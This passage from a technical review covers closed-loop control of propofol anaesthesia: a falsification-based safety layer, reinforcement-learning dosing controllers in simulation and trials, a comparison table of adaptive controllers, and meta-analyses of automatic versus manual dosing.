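To make the layer less conservative, Yousefi and colleagues added *falsification*, which here means discarding patient models that the measured blood pressure contradicts. (In software testing, the word often means searching for a case that breaks a safety requirement.) The method is much like the plausible-set rule for insulin sensitivity. The program expresses the fall in blood pressure as a percentage of the starting value, and discards a model if its predicted fall differs from the measured fall by more than 17 percentage points.

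Suppose that after three minutes the blood pressure has fallen by 20 percent. The program discards a model that predicted a fall of 42 percent, because it was off by 22 points, but keeps one that predicted 35 percent. The layer then recalculates its limits for the remaining models and can allow more propofol if the discarded model was one of the restrictive ones. If the blood pressure signal drops out, the program cannot rule out any models, so the current limits stay in place.

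With falsification, all the simulated patients completed induction and reached an index between 40 and 60, while their blood pressure stayed within the 50 percent limit. In recordings from real patients, the first few minutes of blood pressure data were enough to rule out the outlying models, though not to identify the one correct model, which the layer did not need.

The guarantee depends on the patient's true model being in the set, which Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. All the simulated patients came from the set, so the test did not cover anyone outside it. The threshold of 17 points was the largest error seen in 10 patients, so the next patient from the same population has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. If that happens, the program might discard the model that best describes the patient and allow too much propofol. A clinical version would need a wider threshold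 and should alert the anaesthetist if no model fits.

### Reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried reinforcement learning with propofol in people, but only on a small scale. The first study, *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014), tested a controller on volunteers. It was more accurate and stable than other controllers had been in published studies. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the results came from separate studies and the volunteers were not having surgery.

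Later work has mostly moved to simulation. In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020) trained a neural network to turn a propofol infusion on or off every five seconds. In each round, they ran 16 simulated cases, kept roughly the best 30 percent, and adjusted the network to make the actions in those cases more likely. Between rounds, they randomly changed the patient's age, weight, sensitivity and other traits.

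In 1,000 new simulated cases, the network's typical error was 1.7 percent of the target, compared with 3.4 percent for a PID controller. But the researchers tuned the PID controller with a rule of thumb on one generic patient, so a robust design might have done better. The network also tended to do worse in patients with a low $EC_{50}$, who are the most sensitive to the drug. Training on random patients rewards good results in most of them but doesn't require safety in every one.

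In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one program to dose propofol and another to dose remifentanil. They built their simulator from surgical records, which let them include blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and temperature. A related paper, *Multi-Agent Learning for Precise and Collaborative Control* (2026), reports using about half the total dose clinicians gave. If clinicians rarely gave such low doses, a simulator built from their records provides weak evidence that the patients would have stayed unconscious.

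The newest human study is a randomised trial of reinforcement learning during gastrointestinal endoscopy. According to Tundra Space's registry listing, *Automated Anesthesia System-Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (AAS-GE)*, the trial planned to enrol 164 people aged 18 to 65 between May and October 2025. It uses ciprofol, a close relative of propofol, and tests whether the program succeeds as often as the usual method, used in the control group, in which experienced anaesthetists give the drug (Veeva, *Reinforcement learned automatic anesthesia system during painless gastrointestinal endoscopy*). The trial excludes people with obesity or apnoea, which removes some hidden conditions before the first dose.

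The listings describe the plan but give no results. If half the participants are in the program's group and none of them has a serious event, the 95 percent upper bound on that group's risk will be about 3.6 percent. Another trial will test a reinforcement-learning program that advises anaesthetists on blood pressure during surgery, but Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia* lists it as not yet recruiting.

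### Which controllers learn on the patient

A controller with fixed gains still gives different doses to different patients, but only because their readings differ. The table compares what each controller changes during treatment.

| Controller | At the first dose | What changes later | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PID for children | Fixed gains | Nothing | Children |
| Soltesz and colleagues, retuned PID | Gains for average sensitivity | Gains, once before surgery | Simulated patients |
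| Mihai and colleagues | Standard fast infusion | Controller, once during induction | Simulated patients |
| Yousefi and colleagues, with falsification | Limits safe for all models | Limits, as models drop out | Simulated patients |
| *An Adaptive Neuro-fuzzy Strategy in Closed-loop Control of Anesthesia* | Initial parameters | Parameters, continuously | Simulated patients |
| Schamberg and colleagues | Trained policy | Nothing | Simulated patients |

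In *The accuracy and clinical feasibility of a new Bayesian-based closed-loop control system*, De Smet, Struys and colleagues introduced into clinical practice a controller that adjusts its patient model to the individual. The approach resembles Bayesian dosing of antibiotics.

No controller that learns on the patient appears to try a dose mainly to gain information. Such doses are unnecessary because induction requires a large dose anyway, and the patient's response to it is informative.

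Trials have compared automatic control with manual dosing in many more patients. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* describes a meta-analysis of 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients that favoured automatic control. APSF's *Closed loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia* reports 17.6 percent more time in the target BIS range and less time below 40, with no increase in time above 60. Patients also came off the breathing tube sooner. But they needed drugs to raise their blood pressure about as often as with manual dosing, so the trials do not show that a steadier depth of anaesthesia protected blood pressure.

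These trials compare automatic control with a clinician, so they cannot show whether adapting the controller to the patient adds anything. They can also leave out the start of anaesthesia. In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a randomised trial with 120 participants, automatic control increased the time at adequate depth, but the researchers assessed it only during maintenance, when the children were already unconscious.
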